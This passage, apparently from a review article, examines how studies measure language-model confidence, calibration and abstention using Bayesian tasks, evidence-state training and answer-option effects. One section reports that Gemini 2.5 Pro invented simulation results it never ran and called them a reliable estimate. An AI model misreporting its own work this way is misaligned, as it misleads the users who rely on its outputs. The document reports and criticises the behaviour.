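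KL = Σ p(exact) × log(p(exact) / p(model))

The sum has one term for each protein. For Gemma's answer without reasoning, it is about 0.32 with natural logarithms. The measure becomes much larger when a model rules out something that is still possible. If the model gives zero probability to a protein whose true probability is 0.26, the study replaces the zero with one in a million, and that protein alone adds about 3.2.

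A harder version of ProteinWorld has likelihoods that no simple formula gives, so one has to estimate them by simulation. Filbry and colleagues report scores on this version only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025. One example shows what happened:

| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
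| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning only, the model correctly identified that it needed a simulation. It couldn't run one, but it reported made-up results as if it had. When the instructions ruled out simulation, it used rough approximations and wrongly excluded two proteins. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and came very close to the reference, which is itself a simulated estimate. Not all reasoning models invent results in this way, since Gemma 4 31B identified that it couldn't run code and didn't make up any output.

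Newer models can do these calculations, at least when the prompt states every quantity. The weak results in BayesBench are therefore little evidence of what current models can do when they reason before answering. But even the newer models did badly without reasoning, so the age of the models alone doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

### How people compare

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons hidden in each round, and then says which one is biased.

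The 46 people who finished the experiment played 4,600 games and were right about 61% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and the best possible strategy gives 67.8%. The best models did about as well as the people.

A player can lose points by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from the colours. To separate these, Guiomar and colleagues kept each player's presses and worked out how often an ideal judge would have been right with the same evidence. People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their conclusions. Eight reasoning models working at high effort lost an average of 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through their conclusions.

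More reasoning mainly improved the models' conclusions. On average, it cut the loss from conclusions by 10.9 points and the loss from poor button choices by only 3.0. GPT-5's loss from conclusions fell from 15.6 points to 1.9, while its loss from button choices fell only from 7.3 to 6.4.

In this task, though, the model only has to name a button, and it can name the right one without weighing the evidence correctly. Guiomar and colleagues print a reasoning trace from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, for a game in which button A had shown 3 reds and 1 green and button C had shown 5 reds and 2 greens. The other two buttons had each shown 1 red and 1 green. The model compared 3/4 with 5/7 and chose A, which was correct.

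A is also the most probable button under Bayes' rule. Each red multiplies a button's weight by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each green multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. That gives A a weight of 1.17, C 0.76 and the other two 0.36 each, so the probability of A is 0.44. But choosing the button with the highest proportion of reds can give the wrong answer. If a button has one red and no greens, all its results are red but its weight is only 1.8, while a button with 8 reds and 1 green has a weight of 22.

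A probability of 0.44 also means that A was more likely to be wrong than right, even though it was the best choice. "A is the most likely, but I wouldn't bet on it" would have described the evidence well, but the instructions allowed only one letter.

### A computed probability is not the model's confidence

Suppose a model reads the story about the bags and answers that the probability that the bag is the mostly red one is 0.84. This probability is the answer to a mathematics problem, and it is different from the model's confidence that the answer is correct. A model that has checked its arithmetic should be nearly certain that 0.84 is correct.

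The question determines which of the two a researcher measures. If the question is "Which bag is it?", the warranted confidence in "the mostly red one" is 0.84, and "probably the mostly red one" is a good answer. If the question is "What is the probability that it's the mostly red bag?", the right answer is 0.84, and it needs no hedge. "There's an 84% chance" contains a probability, but it is as firm a claim about the bags as "he gets $8" is about Sam's change.

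| Reply to "What is the probability?" | Calculation | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| "It's 0.84." | Right | Commits |
| "I think it's about 0.84, but I haven't checked." | Right | Hedges |
| "It's 0.75." | Wrong | Commits |
| "Maybe 0.75? I'm not sure I've done this right." | Wrong | Hedges |

The last reply contains the wrong number, but its hedge is appropriate. If replies were scored only by their distance from 0.84, it would get the same score as the third.

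A model that gets these numbers right has shown that it can find the relevant quantities and combine them, either by itself or by writing a program. This ability is useful for weighing medical or scientific evidence, but it doesn't show that the model hedges when its own answers are likely to be wrong. In the hard version of ProteinWorld, for example, a Python program produced the right probabilities, but that doesn't mean the program was 37% confident in Chronocortin.

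A wrong answer is just as easy to overinterpret. A model that answers 0.75 may have used the proportion of red chips, assumed a different prior or made an arithmetic error. None of these mistakes shows that the model is overconfident in general, and if it also expresses doubt about the number, that doubt may accurately reflect its limits.

Gemini's invented simulation is more worrying because the numbers were wrong and the summary of its reasoning described the result as "a reliable estimate" of the likelihood. If Gemini could detect that it hadn't run a simulation, it should have disclosed this.

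To measure both kinds of confidence, a researcher could ask a model for the probability and then for the chance that its answer is within 0.01 of the correct one. It would help to vary the two separately. Draws of 3 and 1 have the same posterior as draws of 12 and 10, but a model has more chances to miscount the longer list. If it makes more mistakes on that list, its confidence in its answer should fall while the correct answer stays at 0.84. Keeping four draws but replacing the 70/30 bags with 60/40 ones lowers the correct answer to 0.69, and a model that calculates both answers equally well should be just as sure of the second.

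### Withholding the numbers

A researcher can also remove the numbers and say only that one bag is "mostly red" and the other "mostly blue". The evidence is then more like ordinary evidence, and a model can't put the figures into a formula. But the problem no longer has one exact answer. After 3 red draws and 1 blue, a reader who imagines 60/40 bags should give a probability of 0.69 that the bag is the mostly red one, and a reader who imagines 90/10 bags should give 0.99.

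Removing the proportions from the story can change which answers should match. Suppose "mostly red" means any share of red from 50% to 100%, all equally likely, and the other bag is its mirror image. Then drawing 3 red and 1 blue warrants a confidence of 0.81, but 12 red and 10 blue warrants only 0.66. The 12 and 10 split suggests that neither bag is very lopsided, which makes the draws weaker evidence of which bag they came from. So a model that is less confident after 12 and 10 than after 3 and 1 is making a mistake if the story gives the proportions, but may be reasoning well if it doesn't.

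One way to grade such answers is to ask the model for its own likelihoods and check whether its conclusion follows from them. Filbry and colleagues did this with 20 Questions, the game in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Suppose a duck and a penguin are the only animals left, both equally likely, and the answer to "Can it fly?" is no. If the model assigns this answer a probability of 0.99 for a penguin and 0.05 for a duck, it should now give the penguin a probability of 0.95. A probability of 0.67 would be inconsistent with the model's own likelihoods.

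Without reasoning, none of the five models stayed consistent over many questions. Reasoning helped all three that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions. This test can't show that a model is right about animals, because a model that answered that penguins can fly might still be perfectly consistent.

It also works badly when models give extreme likelihoods. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a set of psychology experiments in which people state their own priors and likelihoods. In one, 99.0% of the likelihood ratios from GPT-4o and 95.6% of those from Claude were infinite, meaning the model had called the evidence impossible under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives complete certainty, whatever the prior was. Such answers show very little about how a model weighs evidence that is possible under both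 hypotheses.

A model's consistency also depends on whether it can see its earlier answers. Filbry and colleagues asked three models about real future events and checked whether their answers followed simple rules, such as that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a contradiction, although the count includes very small ones.

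When the questions came one after another in the same chat, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B. But a model that can see its earlier answer of "35%" can stay consistent just by subtracting it from 100, so asking in separate chats is a better test of whether the model has a stable confidence of its own.

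## Scenarios with partial, conflicting or unreliable evidence

In one version of a story, a neighbour says she saw someone put a toy in the blue box. In another, she only heard about it from a friend. A reader should be more confident that the toy is in the blue box if she saw it herself. As with most everyday evidence, though, the reader can't calculate how much more confident to be, because the story doesn't include how often the neighbour or her friend is right.

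Researchers can judge a model's confidence in two ways when there is no exact answer to compare it with. They can check only whether it changes in the right direction, for example whether it is higher when the source is more reliable. Or they can measure how often that model answers correctly given each set of evidence, and treat that success rate as the confidence it should have. The same response can meet one standard and fail the other.

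### Checking the direction

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, took their directions from Bayesian epistemology, a branch of philosophy that treats degrees of belief as probabilities. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

- E confirms H if P(H | E) > P(H)
- E disconfirms H if P(H | E) < P(H)
- E is irrelevant to H if P(H | E) = P(H).

They also assumed that stronger evidence should leave H with a higher probability than weaker evidence does.

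Their questions came from collections of science questions, trivia and grade-school mathematics. Each question had a passage or worked solution supporting the right answer, which Kim and colleagues altered in five ways:

- Incomplete evidence keeps about half of the sentences.
- Conflicting evidence replaces every sentence with a false one on the same topic.
- Contradictory evidence keeps the original and adds false versions of half its sentences.
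- Irrelevant evidence belongs to a different question.
- Coincidental evidence reaches the right answer by luck. In one passage, someone at a trivia night guesses "hemoglobin" mainly because it sounds scientific.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both old now, so this is an early result. The table shows their stated confidence and accuracy on the science questions.

| Evidence | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-3.5 accuracy | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
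|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Original | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Incomplete | 92.8% | 77.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% |
| Contradictory | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Coincidental | 83.5% | 85.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |
| Conflicting | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |

The original evidence raised stated confidence in both models on all three question sets, as it should. The other results are harder to interpret.

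Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of conflicting evidence on stated confidence (p = 0.99). But their test compared only six averages, one for each model on each question set. Five fell by 2 to 5 points and the other rose by 19, so the changes cancelled out. The rise came from GPT-3.5 on the mathematics problems, where false worked solutions raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

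The test for disconfirmation only works if H stays the same. Here the model gave a new answer each time and its confidence in that answer, so the result doesn't show the bad failure it seems to. If a false solution leads to 18 and the model answers 18, the evidence it was shown does support 18. To test disconfirmation, a researcher should fix one answer and ask for the model's confidence in it with and without the evidence.

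Contradictory evidence hardly changed confidence compared with the original passage. A reader who can't tell whether a claim or its denial is true should become less sure. But both models were about as accurate as before, perhaps because they knew enough science to recognise the false sentences. An invented story would remove that advantage, because a model couldn't use general knowledge to choose between a note saying the toy is in the blue box and another saying it isn't.

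The two standards give opposite results when the evidence is irrelevant. When GPT-3.5 was given a passage that belonged to another question, its confidence and accuracy both fell by 14 points. Judged by direction, the fall in confidence was a mistake, because an irrelevant passage shouldn't change confidence at all, but it was about right judged by success rate. The passage seems to have distracted the model, though less so when it came from a different question set.

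### When a weak source is right

Kim and colleagues also compared stronger and weaker evidence for the same answer. They varied the source (a leading expert or an anonymous post), the amount of detail, the date, and whether the finding came from a controlled experiment or eyewitnesses. Stronger evidence significantly raised stated confidence and sampling consistency, but not token probability. It made no significant difference to accuracy.

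They published exact figures for a third model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which Google released in 2024.

| What varied | Stated confidence, stronger → weaker | Accuracy, stronger → weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 98.1% → 82.2% | 86.5% → 85.5% |
| Detail | 97.6% → 94.4% | 79.5% → 87.0% |
| Date | 96.5% → 91.7% | 86.0% → 76.0% |
| Experiment or observation | 97.4% → 93.3% | 83.0% → 78.5% |

Replacing an expert source with an anonymous one lowered confidence by 16 points but accuracy by only 1, probably because the "weaker" evidence usually still named the right answer. In one example that Kim and colleagues used to generate the evidence, a gardening blog correctly traces certain soils to volcanic ash.

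A reader who doesn't know how the test was built should trust the blog less than the expert sources, because blogs like it are often wrong, even though this one happens to be right. But a model whose confidence matched its success rate would have been about equally confident in both versions. Gemini's drop in confidence with the blog improved its calibration, because its 98% confidence with the expert sources was far too high.

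Coincidental evidence raises the same problem. It increased GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions by 18 points, while stated confidence fell by 2. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't handle such evidence well. But a stranger's guess shouldn't make anyone much more confident, so the stated confidence is easy to defend. Token probability, however, rose from 0.67 to 0.79.

Researchers could avoid this conflict by making weak sources wrong more often. If anonymous posts named the wrong answer in four scenarios out of ten and expert reports in one out of ten, a model with lower confidence in the posts would match the expected direction and be better calibrated. Researchers should also check whether people agree with the expected directions, which Kim and colleagues didn't do. A centuries-old observation can be good evidence about the tides, and a more detailed report isn't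 always more reliable.

### Measuring how often the model succeeds

In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) used success rates instead. They define evidence-state calibration as confidence that matches the chance of answering correctly and changes by the same amount as that chance when new evidence changes it. Their method, SuffiCE, trains a model to meet this standard.

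One of their three datasets, MuSiQue, contains questions that need three separate Wikipedia paragraphs. For these, the method works as follows.

1. Build the evidence states. The model sees the question with none, one, two or all three of the supporting paragraphs.
2. Hide the amount of evidence. Related but unhelpful paragraphs, called distractors, fill the gaps, so that every state except the bare question has three paragraphs. All the states of a question keep the same shuffled order, so neither the number nor the position of the paragraphs reveals which state it is.
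3. Estimate the success rate. The model answers ten times from each state, and if six answers are right, the rate is 0.6.
4. Read the model's confidence before it answers. A separate prompt asks whether the information is sufficient, with A for "answer now" and S for "seek more information". Confidence is the token probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and S.
5. Train a copy of the model to bring this confidence closer to the success rate.

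The training minimises the following loss, where p is the measured success rate and c is the confidence:

loss = −p × log(c) − (1 − p) × log(1 − c)

When the success rate is 0.6, the loss is smallest at a confidence of 0.6. Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but the errors average out across the training examples, so they don't bias the confidence.

The other two datasets are medical. MIMIC contains real emergency admissions, and the model chooses between four abdominal diseases. MedQA contains cases based on medical licensing questions, and the model names the diagnosis without a list of options. The states add different combinations of physical examination, imaging and other tests to the patient's history. MedQA's patients are fictional, but the medical facts are real, so a model can also draw on medical knowledge from its training.

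### Calibrated but insensitive to evidence

Suppose a model answers correctly 20% of the time with one set of evidence about a problem, 50% with another and 80% with a third. If its confidence is 0.5 in all three cases, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence does not reflect the evidence.

Li, Shung and Stadie separate these two aspects by splitting the squared error. For one problem with m evidence states, let e be the confidence minus the success rate in each state, and let ē be the average of e over the states:

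average of e² = ē² + (1/m) × Σ (e − ē)²

ē² is the between-problem error, which measures how far the model's average confidence on this problem is from its average success. The remaining term is the within-problem error, which is zero only if confidence changes by exactly as much as success does from one state to another. For a whole dataset, both terms are averages over problems, weighted toward problems with more states.

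The constant confidence of 0.5 has errors of 0.3, 0 and −0.3. These average zero, so the between-problem error is zero. The within-problem error is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06, and it would be the same for any other constant.

| Confidence in the three states | Between-problem error | Within-problem error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
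| 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.027 | 0.117 |

The model in the middle row is always overconfident by 0.1, but its evidence sensitivity is perfect. The model in the last row is also always overconfident, and its confidence rises only a third as much as it should when the evidence improves. A test that checked only whether confidence rises with better evidence would miss both problems.

### What the models did before and after training

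Li, Shung and Stadie trained and tested four recent open models. They measured sensitivity to evidence with the "change correlation", which compares changes in a model's confidence with changes in its success when evidence is added to a problem. A model gets no credit for confidence that rises by the same amount with every addition. These are the results on MuSiQue.

| Model | Brier score, before → after | Change correlation, before → after |
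|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.184 → 0.134 | 0.430 → 0.632 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.182 → 0.092 | 0.274 → 0.717 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.197 → 0.078 | 0.356 → 0.666 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.122 → 0.086 | 0.335 → 0.606 |

Across all models and datasets, training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60%. Rescaling the untrained confidence to fit the success rates did less well, because rescaling can't change which states get higher confidence than others.

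Before training, confidence tended to follow the amount of relevant evidence, whether or not it was enough to answer the question. For example, one question asks who was appointed arbitrator by the first convert to the most common religion in Southeast Asia. The first paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, the second identifies the convert as Ali, and the third names the man Ali appointed. On questions like this, confidence before training averaged 0.71 after the first two paragraphs, but the success rate was 0.06. Training lowered the average confidence to 0.16.

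A medical case shows the same problem. A two-day-old boy is vomiting and has a swollen abdomen. An X-ray suggests a bowel blockage, but only a biopsy can confirm Hirschsprung disease. The figures are for Qwen3.5 9B.

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
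| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The untrained model has a mean squared error of about 0.25 on this case, with 0.15 from between-problem error and 0.10 from within-problem error. Training cuts each to about 0.01. The trained model's confidence still doesn't reflect the rise in success from 0.20 to 0.40, but that difference of two answers out of ten could easily be chance.

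The trained models were better at identifying which evidence mattered than at judging how much it mattered. On MuSiQue, their changes in confidence still differed from the changes in success by 24 to 29 percentage points on average, compared with 31 to 38 before training.

The level of confidence also didn't carry over between datasets. After training on MedQA, Qwen3.5 9B was too cautious on MIMIC, where most answers are right. Its Brier score there was worse than the untrained model's (0.167 against 0.124), although it ranked the MIMIC states better. Training on MIMIC left the model overconfident on MedQA.

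However, training on varied evidence mattered. When Li, Shung and Stadie trained the same model for the same number of steps on complete evidence only, its change correlation on MuSiQue was 0.532 instead of 0.666. That model could learn which problems were hard, but its training had no examples of what happens when a piece of evidence is missing.

### Whether confidence falls when evidence is removed

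Some studies find that confidence hardly changes when a model loses much of its evidence. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. When the model saw only 6 still frames from each video instead of up to 18, its stated confidence fell by about 3 points and its token probability rose slightly. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not reliably show when it lacks the evidence to answer.

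Kim and colleagues also deleted 30%, 50% or 80% of the sentences in the supporting passages, and confidence sometimes fell a lot. The table compares Ortiz's results with GPT-4o's after 80% of the sentences were deleted.

| Evidence removed | Reading of confidence | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video frames | Stated | 83.2% → 80.4% | 76.4% → 72.6% |
| Video frames | Token probability | 87.0% → 87.6% | 82.4% → 81.3% |
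| Sentences, science | Stated | 98.6% → 90.9% | 91.5% → 76.4% |
| Sentences, science | Token probability | 79.9% → 66.9% | 92.0% → 77.5% |
| Sentences, mathematics | Stated | 99.1% → 96.4% | 97.0% → 58.5% |
| Sentences, mathematics | Token probability | 86.5% → 59.9% | 97.0% → 59.0% |

Accounting for accuracy removes much of the disagreement. Six frames can show nearly everything that 18 do, and the model's accuracy fell by only 4 points when it stated its confidence and 1 point in the format used for token probability. Given such small drops in accuracy, it was nearly right for confidence to barely move. Ortiz instead compares the fall in confidence with the two-thirds reduction in frames.

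The error rate among answers that met a threshold on stated confidence also stayed about the same when the model had fewer frames. With 18 frames, the model gave 64% of its answers with a confidence of at least 0.71, and 9.4% of those were wrong. With 6 frames, 54% of its answers met that threshold, and 9.3% of those were wrong.

Ortiz has a somewhat stronger case from a test in which the model was given only the first half of each video. Accuracy fell by 5 points and average token probability by 1. That gap is still small for 300 questions, and the test doesn't show how the model behaves when the missing half contains the only evidence for the answer. A better test would identify those questions in advance, as Li, Shung and Stadie did with the last paragraph in a chain.

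The results also depend on how confidence is measured. On the mathematics problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 38 points and its token probability by 27, but its stated confidence fell by less than 3. On MuSiQue, the better measure depended on the model. Before training, stated confidence followed changes in success better than the probability of "answer now" did for Qwen3.8 27B (0.345 against 0.274), but worse for Qwen3.5 4B (0.224 against 0.335).

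These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the model, because Ortiz and Kim and colleagues used different models on different tasks. That would require giving several models the same evidence states and taking every measure of confidence from each.

### Enough evidence for which model?

Using success as the standard also gives an odd result for the mathematics problems. Their "evidence" was a worked solution, so deleting most of it left the problem intact, and the remaining information still determined the answer. But the instructions asked GPT-4o for a short guess without an explanation, and it was much less accurate without the solution to read. By the success standard, the remaining evidence was therefore insufficient.

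Li, Shung and Stadie define evidence as sufficient when the model can reach the right answer using that evidence and what it already knows. They accept that the same evidence state can therefore be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. Given the same states on MuSiQue's test questions, Kimi K2.6 was right 43% of the time on average and Qwen3.5 9B 25%.

Whether evidence is sufficient for a model can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply written rules, such as a policy on who may export data, and let it reason only when its initial confidence was below 90%. Reasoning raised its accuracy on those cases from 57% to 93% without any new evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie measured success with reasoning turned off, so their rates would probably change if the models could reason first.

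This is a sensible standard for deciding whether to answer or order another test. A doctor using a model cares whether its diagnosis is likely to be right, and complete evidence doesn't help if the model can't interpret it. Given all three paragraphs for one MuSiQue question, Qwen3.5 9B answered correctly in only two of ten attempts, so its trained confidence of 0.19 was a useful warning.

Matching confidence to success rate is a worse standard for testing whether a model respects the limits of its evidence, because it counts lucky guesses. Suppose the story about the toy rules out only the red box, and the answer key puts the toy in the blue one. A model that always guesses blue is right 100% of the time, so by this standard it should be completely confident. But the story leaves two boxes open, so a model that says "it may be in the blue box" has understood it better.

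Training on many problems reduces the effect of luck on the scores but doesn't remove it. If two stories look alike and the guess is right in only one of them, the success rates are 1 and 0. A model without access to the answer key does best by giving 0.5 both times, which still results in a squared error of 0.25 on each.

In invented scenarios, researchers can make the success rate match the evidence by varying the truth without changing what the model reads. If the toy is in the green box in half of the stories and the blue box in the other half, always guessing blue succeeds only half the time. Researchers can't do this with real patients or historical facts, but they can measure how often the model answers correctly without any evidence, as Li, Shung and Stadie did on MuSiQue. If a model is right 90% of the time from the question alone, high confidence after an uninformative paragraph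 may reflect what it knew beforehand.

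## Whether a hedge shows that the model is uncertain

Suppose a model answers that the toy "must be in the blue box" when the story excludes both other boxes, and that it "may be in the blue box" when the story excludes only the red one. It's tempting to conclude that the model was less confident the second time. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The model read the scenario as its writer intended.
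2. The change in the evidence caused the change in wording.
3. The model's response threshold stayed the same.
4. The model's own estimate of being right changed, and its wording followed that estimate and not a surface cue in the text.

If any of them is false, the same two answers can come from a model whose confidence never changed.

### Misread scenarios

A model may be right to hedge when it reads a story in a way the writer didn't foresee. The answer to one logic problem in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* depends on the meaning of "or". The premises imply that Jack is human and state that he is "either a human or a phone". The model has to judge the statement that Jack is a thing and an iPhone, which the answer key marks as false. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, answered "uncertain", and the study counts this as abstaining on a problem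 the model could solve.

The answer key is right if "either ... or" means one or the other but not both, because then Jack can't be a phone of any kind. But logicians usually let "or" include both, and no premise says that a human can't be a phone. On that reading, the premises don't settle the question, and "uncertain" is correct. Few people would take this possibility into account, but a model working through a formal logic problem might.

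Instructions can also lead a model to abstain when it has no particular doubt about its own knowledge. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. A model that believed the warning could abstain because it suspected the question was faulty.

A comprehension check can catch many misreadings. The researcher asks which boxes the toy could still be in, using a separate chat so that the check doesn't influence the answer. If the model lists all three after reading that the red one is empty, its "may" is no evidence of how it handles two remaining possibilities. People should take the same check, because if they disagree about which boxes are still possible, the story is probably unclear.

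### What an "Unknown" option adds

Changing the answer options can also change a model's answers, even when the evidence stays the same. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, first published in 2025 and revised in 2026, calls one such effect "abstention inflation". Its main experiments gave three recent models 1,000 logic problems, each with facts that determined whether the answer was true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial deduction problems full of nonsense facts, and half from FOLIO, whose problems are in more natural language. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then did the problems again with "Unknown" as a third option.

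| Model and problem set | Right, two options | Right, with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
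| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. A partner company hosted the models on its own servers, and according to the study, these versions performed very differently from the public ones.

The researchers also replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". The models chose the random word nearly as often, and the rate changed by at most 6.2 points. The researchers concluded that an extra option triggers abstention whatever it means. But the models were still asked whether each statement was true, false or undetermined, so "Cerulean" was the only way left to answer "undetermined". One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. With the two-option prompt, the models were asked only whether the statement was true or false, so the researchers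 had changed the question as well as the options.

They then removed the third option and asked again about the problems on which the models had abstained. This time the models got 66% right, which the study takes as proof that they could have answered all along. With only two options, though, guessing gets 50%. If a model knows a share *a* of the answers and tosses a coin for the rest, then

a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.66, so a = 0.32

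The study's appendix contains the same calculation. On these assumptions, about a third of the models' answers came from knowledge and the rest were guesses. For the guesses, "Unknown" was a fair description of the models' position.

Even a third may be too high, because the follow-up message told the models that the problem could be reasoned out. That hints that "Unknown" was wrong, and the first run contained no such hint. If the remaining answers were about as accurate in both runs, the models had originally been right on about 57% of the problems they later abstained on (19.8 divided by 34.5), and the known share would be 15%.

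Coin-flip guessing is also an assumption. A model that is 66% sure of every answer would also get 66% right, while being unsure of all of them. A model that answers "False" whenever it can't find a proof could do just as well without any information about the answers, if two thirds of the problems it abstained on were false.

GPT-5.4-nano's results on FLD look more like evidence for genuine uncertainty than against it. The study presents them as its clearest case against it, because the model abstained on more problems than it had previously got right. But with two options, an accuracy of 61.9% fits a model that can solve 24% of the problems and guesses on the other 76%, so abstaining on 69% is about what we would expect if the model abstained whenever it would otherwise guess. When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option, the model's accuracy on the problems it had abstained on was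 52.5%, no better than guessing. In every row of the table, accuracy on the problems a model still answered was higher than its original accuracy, so the models were abstaining mostly on problems that were hard for them.

The models did lean towards "Unknown", however. They chose it for 85.1% of a separate group of undetermined problems and 34.5% of the solvable ones. A rough signal detection calculation gives a d′ of 1.44, which indicates that the models could tell the two kinds apart, and a criterion of −0.32, which reflects their lean towards "Unknown".

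The rate also depended heavily on the type of question. On LogiQA, a set of four-option logic questions, GPT-5.4-nano got 50.6% right, which fits knowing about a third of the answers and guessing the rest. It chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of the questions. The model may have been guessing about equally often on LogiQA and FLD, even though comparing 5.6% with 69% would suggest that it was far less sure about FLD.

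### Where the abstention arises

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* also argues that the models work out the right answer and then override it at the last moment. If so, an abstention may not mean that the model is uncertain. The evidence comes from reasoning traces and from the models' layers, the successive stages of computation that lead to each word.

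The researchers checked the reasoning traces with a small classifier that judges whether one text supports or contradicts another. It failed to recover the right label from 34.4% of traces written without the "Unknown" option and 37.0% of those written with it. Accuracy had fallen by nearly 20 points, so the reasoning seemed to worsen less than the answers did. On the problems where models abstained, however, the classifier found the right answer in 40.6% of traces and its opposite in 37.4%, which is close to an even split. The researchers concede that the traces don't establish the claim by themselves.

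One pair of traces suggests a different explanation. Without the third option, GPT-5.4-nano linked five facts and proved that "Kendra is presidential". With the option, it noted that one of the links wasn't stated directly in any fact, and stopped before finding a proof, so it had no finished proof to override. Having an easier answer available may have made it give up sooner.

The researchers converted the hidden states of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, into word probabilities at each of 33 layers. Offering "Unknown" as an answer raised that word's probability mainly in the last eight layers. The rise was largest after instruction tuning, in which developers train a model on example requests and replies. But the researchers didn't check whether the middle layers favoured the correct "true" or "false", so the result doesn't show that "Unknown" displaces a right answer.

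Matched pairs protect against most of this if both versions offer the same options. An "Unknown" option might raise the hedging rate in both versions, but it can't easily explain why a model hedges in only one. Researchers also need a third version with a neutral edit, which changes the text but not what follows from it. For example, the toy story could say that the toy isn't in the red box and isn't in the basket. This version has as many exclusions as the determinate one, but the toy could still be in either of two boxes. A model that switches from "may" to "must" after this edit is responding to the number of exclusions.

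### How a threshold turns confidence into an answer

Two models with the same confidence can still behave differently. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *k* points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can expect to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

This is more than the 0 points for abstaining whenever

p > k/(1 + k)

The threshold is 0.5 with a penalty of 1, 0.8 with a penalty of 4, and 0.9 with a penalty of 9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on another scale. For a threshold of 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. According to the paper, such a rule gives a model a reason to abstain but no information about how likely its answer is to be right.

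Suppose Models E and F both have confidences of 0.55, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.95 on four questions, and a correct answer earns 1 point. Model E behaves as if a mistake loses 1 point, and answers all four. Model F behaves as if a mistake loses 4 points, and abstains on the first two. On the second question, the expected score for answering is 0.4 points under Model E's penalty and -0.5 under Model F's. Anyone who saw only their replies would think that Model F was less sure.

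Real models seem to differ at least this much. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimated that GPT-4o was equally likely to abstain or answer when its confidence was about 77%, while Gemma 27B reached that point at 39%. At 60% confidence, GPT-4o would usually abstain and Gemma would usually answer.

A model's threshold can also change from one version to the next. Liu and colleagues found that one generation of DeepSeek agents was about as good as the previous one at telling when to abstain (a d′ of 1.32 against 1.27), but its criterion had risen from 0.49 to 0.76, so it acted more readily. Both figures rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, so the newer model was better at telling when to abstain and more inclined to act.

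### Whether models adjust to the penalty

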